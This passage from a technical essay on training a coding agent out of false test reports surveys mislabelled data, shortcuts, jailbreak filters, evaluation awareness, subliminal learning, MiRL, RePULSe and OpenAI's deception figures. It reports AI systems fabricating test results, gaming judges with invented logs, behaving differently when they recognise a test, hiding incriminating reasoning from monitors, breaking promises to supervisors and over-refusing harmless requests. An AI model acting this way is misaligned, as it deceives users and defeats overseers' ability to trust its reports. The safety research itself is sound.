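Suppose the developer asks the generator to repair the test runner, and the generator writes a runner that still doesn't start. The label now gives "all 48 tests pass" as the right report, so an agent that truthfully says it could not run the tests gets 0, and one that makes up a pass gets 1.

Under group relative policy optimization, if 12 of 16 rollouts are honest and 4 are false, a mislabelled case gives each false report an advantage of +1.73, the same as each honest report received in the earlier example. The mislabelled case therefore reinforces the target behaviour about as strongly as a correctly labelled case discourages it.

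An augmentation is a rule, so its errors tend to cluster. If the repair fails in every Go project, for example, the agent can learn to report honestly in general but make up results in Go. A few errors scattered at random would probably do little harm, since a 5% error rate leaves 19 sound cases for every bad one.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase meant to change only style may alter the content, which is one reason they used unrelated questions for their ties. For example, a generator that tidies up a test log might drop the line showing that the run stopped early. A claim that everything passed would then be consistent with everything the agent can see.

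For test reports, the best protection is to take the label from the environment. After every change to a case, even a supposedly harmless one, a program should run the test suite, record the result, and discard the case if the result does not match the intended answer. Flattery has no such test, so the developer has to rely on a judge and have people read a sample of cases from each augmentation rule. Sampling from the whole set instead could miss a faulty rule that produced only a small share of the cases.

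### Surface shortcuts

Even correctly labelled cases can teach the wrong rule. Suppose 90% of the failure cases mention a deadline, but only 10% of the contrast cases do. An agent that admits failure whenever it sees a deadline, and otherwise claims success, would be right 90% of the time without looking at any test results. Length and odd formatting can also be shortcuts.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of shortcut. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. In each run they attached a meaningless tag to all the questions of one kind, then tested the agent on new mathematics problems with and without the tag. When the factual questions had carried a tag resembling a web index label, the agent searched the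 web on 40.1% of simple mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it.

The agent's accuracy on those problems hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed the shortcut. Similarly, a user's mention of a deadline could prompt a coding agent to say that it couldn't run the tests. If the test runner really is missing, the report is correct, but the agent hasn't learned to base it on whether the runner is available.

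Tags attached to the mathematics problems had little effect. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed roughly flat. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. Two kinds of task are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the rule holds, a model is most likely to learn shortcuts just as a correction starts to work. The shortcut disappeared when they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a judge considered unnecessary. Similarly, developers could reward the coding agent for checking the evidence as well as for its final sentence.

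When contrast cases are missing or too easy, a model trained to refuse harmful requests can also learn to refuse harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned small models to refuse harmful requests. Two of them resisted more than 90% of attacks, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes such over-refusal partly to stock phrases. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same sentence, the model can learn to associate that sentence with particular words in the request.

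Adding ordinary harmless data doesn't reliably fix this. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that a general collection of harmless instructions left strong over-refusal, while harmless requests built around the same triggering words worked much better. For example, "drop" and "execute" are alarming in some requests but routine in a database query. Contrast cases therefore have to resemble the failures closely, as the benign counterparts in A3 do. Unrelated conversations, such as ones about recipes, wouldn't teach the coding agent when it may say that the tests passed.

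### A check before training

Before training, a developer can look for shortcuts by testing whether a simple classifier can tell failure cases from contrast cases using features that should not matter. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied this check to TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The version it examined has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. A logistic regression classifier that used only six surface features of the answers, and no information from the questions, identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

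For the coding agent, the check could work as follows.

1. List features that should have no bearing on the right report, such as the length of the request, the number of files, the programming language, words like "urgent", and the number of steps before the report.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict from these features whether each case is a failure case or a contrast case. Keep all variations of one original on the same side of each split between training and testing.
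3. Look at the AUC. A value near 0.5 is good, because it means that the classifier is guessing. With 200 cases of each kind, chance alone would usually put it between about 0.44 and 0.56.
4. If it is clearly higher, find the features with the most weight, balance them between the two groups and run the check again.

Repeating this with a classifier that is given the words in each case can catch cues missing from the list in step 1, which covers only what the developer thought of. The classifier's input should exclude the evidence that determines the answer, such as the runner's error message, because that evidence is supposed to predict the answer. The developer should still vary the wording of the message.

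Building the cases in pairs prevents most of these problems. Wu and Wei (2026) used this approach in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* to make training data for classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They found that in many public safety datasets the words alone give away the label, so they built *minimal pairs*, two examples that differ only in the part that determines the label. In one pair, a request about printing passable banknotes becomes harmless when the notes are changed to stage money. Wu and Wei also tracked words that kept appearing on one side during generation and used them on the other side in later pairs. If a failure case and its contrast case share the same user, deadline and files, none of those details can predict which case is which.

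After training, the developer can use Yang, Zhang and colleagues' test to check whether the agent still learned a shortcut. The developer gives the corrected agent the same cases with and without a deadline. If its reports change, the corrected behaviour depends partly on the deadline.

### From a few failures to a training set

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of expanding a few observed failures into a training set. The failures were *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Peng and colleagues took six known jailbreaking strategies and assumed that the developer had seen only one successful example of each. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example and then imitated it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 times per strategy. The researchers used these imitations to build five kinds of defence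 around three language models.

The best defence was a small model, fine-tuned on the generated attacks and on harmless requests, that filters each prompt before the main model reads it. It cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions it had not seen. A filter made of text-matching rules also did well on the original strategies, but its performance dropped much more on the altered ones, presumably because its rules depended on the wording.

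Training on more generated variations made the fine-tuned filter much better at blocking attacks. The share of attacks that got past it, across both sets of tests, fell from about 12% with no variations to about 1.3% with all of them. Peng and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant by repeating the observed examples, so the improvement must have come from the variations. Using a more capable generator helped less, and not consistently.

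The experiment is weakest on harmless requests. The filter's harmless training examples were ordinary user requests from WildChat, a public collection, and Peng and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on the same collection. Refusals rose only slightly, but this gives little evidence about harmless requests that resemble attacks. The experiment also leaves the main model unchanged. A filter only has to decide whether to block a prompt, while a corrected agent has to write the right report, so the 93.6% is encouraging for the method of generating cases but doesn't predict how well a correction would work.

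Sangfor Technologies, a security company, has since put a more careful version into production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which updates a small filter whenever people confirm a new kind of failure in live traffic. It starts from at least 30 examples and generates about 4,000 cases, roughly half harmful and half harmless.

The system creates variations differently for a new disguise than for a new subject. If attackers have found a new way to disguise requests, the system extracts the rules of the disguise and applies them to requests it already has labels for. The disguise does not change whether a request is harmful, so each request keeps its original label. The system disguises harmless requests too, so that the filter learns not to block a request just because it is disguised. If the subject itself is new, such as help with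 illegal gambling, every harmless case is about that same subject and differs from the harmful ones only in what the user wants. A general instruction to judge harmfulness is too crude to separate such similar cases, so the system writes specific criteria for each new threat and uses them to check the labels.

In the gambling example, the share of harmful requests the filter caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, while the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. These tests used mostly real traffic, which makes them more convincing than tests written by the same generator. Ming and colleagues did not test the system without the close pairs, so the fall in false alarms may have other causes. One may be that the system kept every case the old filter got wrong or classified with low confidence. Training on those cases alone lowered the combined score by eight to nine points,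 so the easy cases were useful too.

In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It took 16 to 24 hours for each of the six that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The threat it failed to deal with was an attack in a language that the generators wrote poorly. Augmentation can only produce variations that the generator can write, and a developer who tests only on generated cases may not notice what is missing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a similar filter, warns that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting and recommends regular attacks by human testers.

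### Scenes that look artificial

The check for shortcuts compares failure cases with contrast cases, so it can't detect features that both share. For example, every synthetic project might sit in a folder with a name like "task_001", and every user might write tidy paragraphs and never change their mind. An agent that is honest everywhere would then earn the same reward as one that is honest only in such folders, and the difference would appear only after release.

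Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognised traditional tests largely by obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It classified only 5.12% of their replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, so a set of cases can be realistic even if the model classifies some of them as tests.

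The model also reasons differently when it detects a test. In tests for *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. In tests for cheating, 76% of runs included reasoning about how the model was being overseen, compared with 0.12% in real use.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training, done with OpenAI, that greatly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. The models were also getting better at recognising the test environments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations.

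Counting how often a model mentions being tested probably understates how often it recognises a test. According to Forkast, a news site, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) objects that such classifiers may be detecting layout, since tests tend to be laid out differently from real prompts. That is a good reason not to conclude that the models understand their situation, but developers still have a problem, because a model can use a difference in layout as a shortcut.

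Better formatting may not be enough for the largest models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists several ways models can recognise a test, including rigid formatting, made-up names, tasks they remember from well-known benchmarks, and reasoning about why anyone would make the request. As its title indicates, larger models rely more on context. A convincing case therefore needs a plausible reason to exist. A repository with one bug, one file and one test is suspicious even if the user writes naturally.

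The simplest way to get such details right is to take them from real work. A developer with permission to use a real session can keep its repository, half-finished files and abrupt user messages, and change only what the augmentation requires. Keeping tool failures as they happened is especially useful. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected failures often trigger misbehaviour, and an invented error message may be cleaner than a real one. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving its long-running internal model, and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. It gives no figures, but this kind of evidence matters most here because the reported improvement was in real work.

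The developer can then rerun the classifier check, this time on synthetic cases and real sessions. If the classifier easily separates them by surface features, an agent probably can too.

### What the generator passes on

A generator may also pass on traits that nobody can see in its text, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called *subliminal learning*. They told a model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the resulting numbers, became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

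How this happens is only partly clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traced most of the effect to a few places in the text where models with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

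The effect is fragile, at least in small open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals and found that the effect depended on the size of the low-rank adapter. With the best adapter size, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, but only 12.9% of the time without the system prompt used in training. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. This makes subliminal learning less alarming in general, but corrections often use low-rank adapters, and deployed products often keep the system prompt used in training.

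Using a generator from a different model family should reduce the risk. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo on numbers generated by Qwen, and vice versa, and found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers in either direction. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary text, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between different architectures, and training cases consist mostly of ordinary text and code.

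In these experiments the student learned to reproduce the generator's text. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes the repository and the user's messages, but the agent learns from its own attempts, so traits probably have less opportunity to pass to it. The risk is greater when the generator also writes example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and greatest when the developer saves effort by having the faulty model write them. The generator and the student then start with the same weights, and the trait that might pass is the behaviour the developer wants to correct. Deleting every visibly false report from the answers might not prevent this.

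*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing countermeasures require the developer to know which trait to look for. A developer correcting a model knows at least one, the fault being corrected. They could measure the failure rate after fine-tuning on the model answers, before any reinforcement learning, to see whether those answers had made the fault worse.

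## Reinforcement learning on the synthetic cases

A developer can train on the synthetic cases with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL), or one followed by the other. A3 used SFT alone, while OpenAI used RL to reward GPT-5 for honest reports. Their models, faults and tests differ too much to show which method is better, so the choice depends mainly on what the developer has available.

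### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a good answer for each case. This is easy when the test runner is missing, because the model should report that the tests could not run. The model learns from every example, including answers it would never have produced itself. SFT also takes fewer resources, because it needs only finished transcripts and no working environment.

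The drawback is that the transcripts cover only the situations their writer encountered. A careful writer runs the tests after every edit, so they never have to write the final report when the last test result is out of date. The coding agent does end up in that situation, and careful transcripts contain no example of what it should say.

RL trains the agent on its own attempts, including the careless ones. It needs an environment that the developer can reset and run many times, a reliable score, and cases where the agent succeeds only some of the time. The agent can word an honest report in its own way, and it isn't trained on example answers that might carry unwanted traits.

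The developer can also turn the model's own attempts into SFT data. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to build model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They instructed a model to serve one party's wishes, kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction and all references to it, and fine-tuned the model on the result. For the coding agent, the instruction could be "report only what the command log shows". This method keeps the agent's own style, but it can only produce examples of behaviour the agent manages when instructed.

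Another option is to train on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, as *direct preference optimization* does. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that such training may not carry over to bad outputs that are missing from the pairs or rare in them.

RL seems the better choice for false test reports, because agents already report honestly some of the time and a program can check much of the result. If the right behaviour almost never appears, a short round of SFT should come first, to give RL something to reinforce.

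### Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward

Group relative policy optimization compares attempts at the same task, so a group in which all the rewards are equal teaches the model nothing. If the agent fails in a share *f* of its attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains both a success and a failure is

1 − *f*¹⁶ − (1 − *f*)¹⁶

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing both failures and successes. The developer would need about 12,600 groups, or roughly 200,000 rollouts, to get 200 groups that provide a training signal about the fault. The chance is 56% at a failure rate of 5%, and over 99% at 27%. It stays the same if the failure and success rates are swapped, so a case in which the agent almost always fails is as useless for training as one in which it almost never does.

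The problem gets worse as training succeeds. When the failure rate on a set of cases drops from 27% to 8%, the share of useful groups drops to 74%, and it keeps falling from there. The last few failures therefore take the most compute to remove. Many recipes discard the equal groups, which saves the compute for an update but not for generating the rollouts.

It helps to try each case a few times before training and keep those with mixed results. PivotRL, a method that trains on single steps of recorded sessions, does this by sampling several actions at each step and keeping the steps where the actions earn different rewards. When Tian and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own method, they sampled eight actions at each of 3,892 steps and kept 1,242. Even then, in 25.3% of the groups of actions sampled during training, every action earned the same reward.

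### Starting just before the failure

In a long task, most of the computation goes to steps the agent already handles well. Suppose the coding agent took 89 steps before writing a false report. Sixteen new rollouts from the beginning would take about 1,440 steps, and few of them would reach the same situation.

The developer can instead start the rollouts from a *failure prefix*, the recorded session up to a point just before or partway into the false report. If the prefix ends at step 89, the model might need to generate only the final message in each rollout. The failure rate from there is also much higher than the overall rate, because the conditions that led to the failure are already in place.

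The prefix has to end before the decision that needs to change. If an edit at step 70 made the agent's test result outdated, training from a prefix that ends at step 89 teaches the agent to check before reporting. Ending the prefix just after the edit lets the agent rerun the tests straight away, but makes the rollouts longer.

A prefix can also end partway through the fault, for example after the agent has written "all tests pass" in its notes. The agent then gets the reward only if it notices the claim and withdraws it. Prefixes that end before the claim give little practice at this, since an agent that doesn't make the claim has nothing to withdraw.

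Restoring a session's text is simple, but the files and running programs must also match it. The developer can save a copy of the environment at every step, which takes a lot of storage, or rerun the recorded commands in a fresh environment. Rerunning fails when a command depends on the time, the network or chance, and Tian and colleagues lost about two-thirds of their prefixes this way. Such losses could harm the coding agent's training, because the agent is likely to make up results when tools fail unpredictably, and those sessions are the hardest to reproduce. A developer who builds the environments from scratch can avoid the problem by scripting each tool's failures.

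### How MiRL finds recurring errors and trains on them

Tian and colleagues' method, misbehaviour-driven RL (MiRL), combines failure prefixes with a reward for avoiding the fault. It corrects agents that work through a command line. Each environment consists of an instruction, an isolated computer system and tests that check the result.

MiRL begins by profiling the model's errors. Qwen3.5-4B attempted 2,017 environments twice each. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each proposed step by whether an experienced engineer might plausibly have done the same. It had only the information available to the smaller model at that point, which did not include whether the task eventually succeeded. It recorded each step it flagged and wrote a better one, so that the session could continue and reveal later errors.

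Claude Opus 5 then sorted the 12,746 wrong steps into kinds. Under its instructions, a description had the right breadth if an agent that learned to avoid the error on half of the examples would also avoid it on the other half. "Repeats a command that just failed, unchanged" meets this test because a single habit explains every example. "Runs a tool on input it cannot accept" does not, because each example requires a different fact about a different tool. The kind must also be common enough to matter.

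Eight kinds of error each accounted for at least 1% of the wrong steps. Together they accounted for 52.1% of the wrong steps, and at least one of the eight appeared in 75.4% of the environments. The remaining wrong steps were mostly errors specific to one task, such as counting video frames from 1 instead of 0, so fixing them would help little with other tasks.

The most common kind, "Makes false claims about tests", has a misleading name. It refers to cases where the agent ran a check that didn't test what it was supposed to. In one example, the agent said it would find out what a program did at a score of 1, but the command it ran produced a score of 7. The agent that tested its plugin against a stand-in made a similar mistake. Claiming that a test passed without running it falls under another of the eight kinds, "Claims success without verification", which made up only 1.7% of the wrong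 steps.

For training, Tian and colleagues sampled 80 prefixes of each kind. After the rerun check, 219 remained, from 189 environments. The model continued from each prefix 16 times. A rollout received a reward of 1 only if the finished task passed its tests and a judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found that the first five steps after the prefix did not repeat the error. Otherwise it received 0. The judge output only yes or no, so the model had no explanation to imitate.

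Each condition prevents a failure that the other would allow. If the reward depended only on the tests, an agent that submitted unchecked work would earn the full reward whenever the work happened to be right, so training could reinforce the carelessness. An agent rewarded only on the judge's verdict could avoid the error by doing nothing useful.

However, the rule doesn't reward honest reporting when a task is impossible. No rollout can pass the tests, so an agent that admits the task is impossible earns the same 0 as one that makes up a result. To correct false reports, training therefore has to define success in these cases as a report that matches the records.

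### What MiRL changed

Tian and colleagues measured four of the eight errors on 20 new prefixes each, with 16 attempts per prefix. They used two judges, the one from training and Qwen3.8-27B. On average, the four errors became 43% to 57% less frequent. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the training judge and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to Qwen3.8-27B. The exception was printing a binary file as text, which was rare to begin with and stayed at about 5%.

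The prefixes were new, but they showed the same kinds of error as the training prefixes and came from the same profiling method, so the test is closer to A3's validation set than to its held-out hypotheses. The four did not include "Claims success without verification", the fault most like the coding agent's.

Training on test results alone did much less to reduce false claims. TMax-4B, a version of the same model trained by a published recipe on environments drawn from a pool of 14,600, still made them in 22.5% of attempts according to the first judge and 28.4% according to the second. It also printed binary files about five times as often as the original model (21.9% against 4.1%). This habit seldom makes a task fail, so training on test results does little to discourage it. The training did almost eliminate responses with no runnable command, which use up the agent's limited number of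 steps. Ordinary training can therefore be enough to correct a fault that directly reduces the model's reward, which a misleading check often does not.

MiRL also improved the model's results on command-line tasks. Tian and colleagues added MiRL's parts one at a time to see which helped.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments, rewarded on tests only | 43.4% | 17.6% |
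| Environments where the errors had occurred | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| The same environments, started from failure prefixes | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with the judge's condition added | 51.8% | 21.3% |

Choosing environments where the model had gone wrong lowered the scores when the rollouts still started from the beginning. These environments were harder, and the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose from 27.3% to 42.9%. A developer who only collects the hardest cases may therefore gain less than one who picks cases at random. The table reports task success, though, and doesn't show how much each part helped reduce the errors.

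With the complete method, 42.2% of groups still had equal rewards, because passing the tests while avoiding the error is harder than doing either alone. The figure was 0.13% for a rival method that mixed test results with a judge's rating from 1 to 10. The rival method cost $770 rather than $1,960, but scored 4.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench Lite. The complete method may have scored higher because its stricter reward reinforced fewer flawed attempts, even though a finer-grained reward gives the model more to learn from in each group.

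Some evidence suggests that MiRL did more than make the model consistent. With one attempt at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, TMax-4B solved more than the original model. With 11 attempts at each, the original caught up, which suggests that TMax-4B had mostly become more reliable at tasks the original could already solve. The MiRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 16, when it solved 39.3% of the tasks at least once. Tian and colleagues suspect that prefixes help because the model has to complete only the rest of a hard task.

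The comparison with TMax-4B on overall ability is less certain. MiRL scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 47.4% for TMax-4B, and used 35% as many rollouts, but both teams used that benchmark to choose which checkpoint to report. In 16 further test runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiRL scored 21.1% and TMax-4B scored 20.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, trained once with each method. The margins of error cover only repeated tests of the same trained model, so a second training run might give different results. MiRL also profiles a model on artificial tasks before training, not on live traffic from a deployed product. Its error-finding method could be applied to logs, but the rerun check would probably discard even more prefixes because real sessions depend on networks and people's changing files.

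Tian and colleagues didn't use contrast cases or measure false positives. Their list of errors may still have provided some protection against overcorrection. An agent that avoided unverified claims by checking everything twice would commit another listed error, "Repeats unnecessary checks", which had its own prefixes in the training set.

### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Failure prefixes make a fault more frequent by changing the situation. Zhao and colleagues instead kept the prompt the same and changed how they sampled outputs. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce the outputs that the first should avoid.

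They illustrated the problem with DistilGPT2, a very small model, which had to complete "This man is a" in at most two tokens. With outputs that short, they could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary RL lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the model rarely produced the words any more and so was rarely penalised for them. RePULSe kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward.

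The second model aims at outputs that are bad but that the first model might still produce. For each output, the target probability is proportional to

*p* × exp(−β × reward)

where *p* is the output's probability under the first model and β sets how strongly to favour bad outputs. Suppose that an honest report has a probability of 0.999 and a reward of 1, and a false one has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −1. With β = 3, the two products are 0.0497 and 0.0201, so false reports make up 29% of the target distribution. They have gone from one sample in a thousand to more than one in four.

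Each training step then does ordinary RL on the first model's own outputs and also directly lowers the probability of the bad outputs found this way. The RL is still necessary because making one false report less likely could make another more likely.

Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe on two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe needs about twice as much sampling per step, so they gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better balance between average quality and the frequency of very bad outputs. The models trained with it also resisted an automated attack better, though that test used only 10 prompts.

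This result may not carry over well to a deployed model. The outputs were at most 100 tokens long, and the advantage depended on training long enough to approach the limit of what ordinary RL could achieve. Zhao and colleagues expect more difficulty with a well-trained model, which may produce too few bad outputs for the second model to learn much from. A developer making a correction usually starts with such a model. The second model could also do harm if someone stole or released it, because it is trained to produce bad outputs.

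The two approaches could work together. A second model would be hard to train if it had to steer an agent through 90 steps towards a false report, but starting from a failure prefix, it would only have to write the report.

### Rewarding GPT-5 for admitting failure

OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on impossible tasks, rewarding it more for honestly admitting failure than for making up a result. This fills the gap in MiRL's reward.

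In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. On questions about missing images, deceptive answers fell from 87% with o3 to 9% with GPT-5.

The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public test of whether a model declines to answer questions that have no proper answer. GPT-5 recognised 53% of such cases and o3 recognised 44%. The missing-image test closely resembles the training cases in which OpenAI had removed part of the request, while AbstentionBench covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. The two tests are scored differently, but the results are consistent with the correction working best on cases similar to those used in training.

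OpenAI also checked conversations representative of real use. A monitor that read each model's written reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a labelled set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If the monitor raised false alarms equally often for both models, false alarms would make up a larger share of GPT-5's flags, and the true improvement would be somewhat greater. Still, about one response in fifty is a lot for a product used at this scale. The two models also differ in much more than this training, so it may not account for all of the improvement.

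The results for later models were uneven. The table gives deception rates from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or representative traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
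| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54–89% |

OpenAI may have changed the tests between releases, so small differences mean little. The large ones show that the rate in real traffic can fall while a particular fault gets much worse. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in real traffic, yet it invented answers about missing images in 54% of cases, and in 88.8% when the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single integer. It kept to the format, which left no room to say that the image was missing. Some of the rise on coding tasks was less serious, because GPT-5.2 tended to build the whole program from scratch when a task didn't match the project, which OpenAI calls arguably benign.

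The missing-image result suggests including cases where honesty conflicts with another instruction, which a developer could easily leave out. This conflict never arises if the model can always answer in a full sentence. For the coding agent, some cases should require a reply of only "pass" or "fail" when neither is true.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, judging from replayed conversations, a very significant increase in deception was unlikely. Cheating was still a problem in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and R&D World quotes OpenAI as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Cheating is broader than false reporting, but fabricated research results closely resemble the fault that OpenAI had tried to remove from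 o3's successor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI attributes the drop to changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading in RL. It also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on that reasoning could therefore miss more misbehaviour, which may account for some of the drop in flags.

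### Learning to please the judge

Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, and the judge can give the wrong behaviour a high score. Suppose it accepts 10% of false claims that the tests passed when they come with no evidence, 90% of those backed by an invented test log, and 85% of honest reports that the tests could not be run. It rejects some honest reports because the agent seems to have given up too soon.

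Before training, almost all the false reports are bare claims, and a developer who compares the judge with human reviewers finds that it is right nearly nine times out of ten. Training then makes bare claims rare, while reports with invented logs, which appeared only occasionally at first, score slightly higher than honest reports and slowly become more common. The judge hasn't changed, but the agent now writes more of the kind of report that the judge gets wrong. A developer should therefore check the judge again during training, on recent rollouts, and especially on those with the highest scores.

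A program that can compare the report with the command log will immediately reject an invented test log. MiRL's requirement that the tests pass gives similar protection. A judge is needed only for the remaining questions, such as whether a test covered what it was reported to cover.

A second judge that isn't used to compute the reward can reveal some of this gaming. In MiRL, false claims about tests fell by 18.6 points according to the training judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by 18.1 points according to the second judge, Qwen3.8-27B. If the model had only learned to exploit quirks of the training judge, the drop according to the second judge should have been much smaller.

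Both judges could still make the same mistakes. The training judge read only five steps, so an agent that delayed its false claim until the sixth could still earn the reward, and any judge reading the same five steps would miss the claim. Qwen3.8-27B was also not entirely independent, because it had flagged the errors that Tian and colleagues used to build the prefixes. A stronger check would be for human reviewers to read the whole session and its command log, at least for a sample.

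### When honesty depends on the grader

Even a perfect judge can't distinguish an agent that has learned to be honest from one that is honest only because it expects a grader to reward it.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, who found that o3 followed its grader more as training went on, separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believes about each. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of artificial articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They trained these beliefs into the model because a model that reads them in its prompt may recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluators want to see.

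They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The models were checkpoints of o3 from a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
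|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Someone who tested it only under that belief would conclude that training had made the model more honest. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify official reports, showed the same pattern.

To compare behaviours with different starting rates, Højmark and colleagues converted each rate *R* to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), and subtracted one result from the other. On this scale, the gap in the promise test is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. They used the same measure for harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference more than the early one did. When the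 documents contrasted users with leadership and didn't involve a grader, the gap changed comparatively little between checkpoints. This makes it less likely that the later model had simply become better at learning from documents.

The effect was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two, and Højmark and colleagues could not determine why. The same kind of experiment on Olmo 3 did not show the effect. But it is strong enough in o3 to matter for corrections, because a correction for false reports adds a grader that rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a fault may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. They cite earlier work on scheming, in which safety training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

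Earlier training that rewarded cheating makes a model more likely to fit its answers to what it believes the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When they reversed the grader's supposed preference on one point of style, the cheating model's choices shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The increase was smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, whose shift rose from 2 points to 15.

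A developer could apply the same measurement before and after a correction. For the coding agent, the developer would teach one copy that graders reward reports of success while users want accuracy, and teach the other copy the reverse. If the difference in how often the two copies make false reports grows after the correction while the ordinary failure rate falls, the correction has probably taught the agent something about its grader as well as about test reports.

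## Preserving the model's other behaviours

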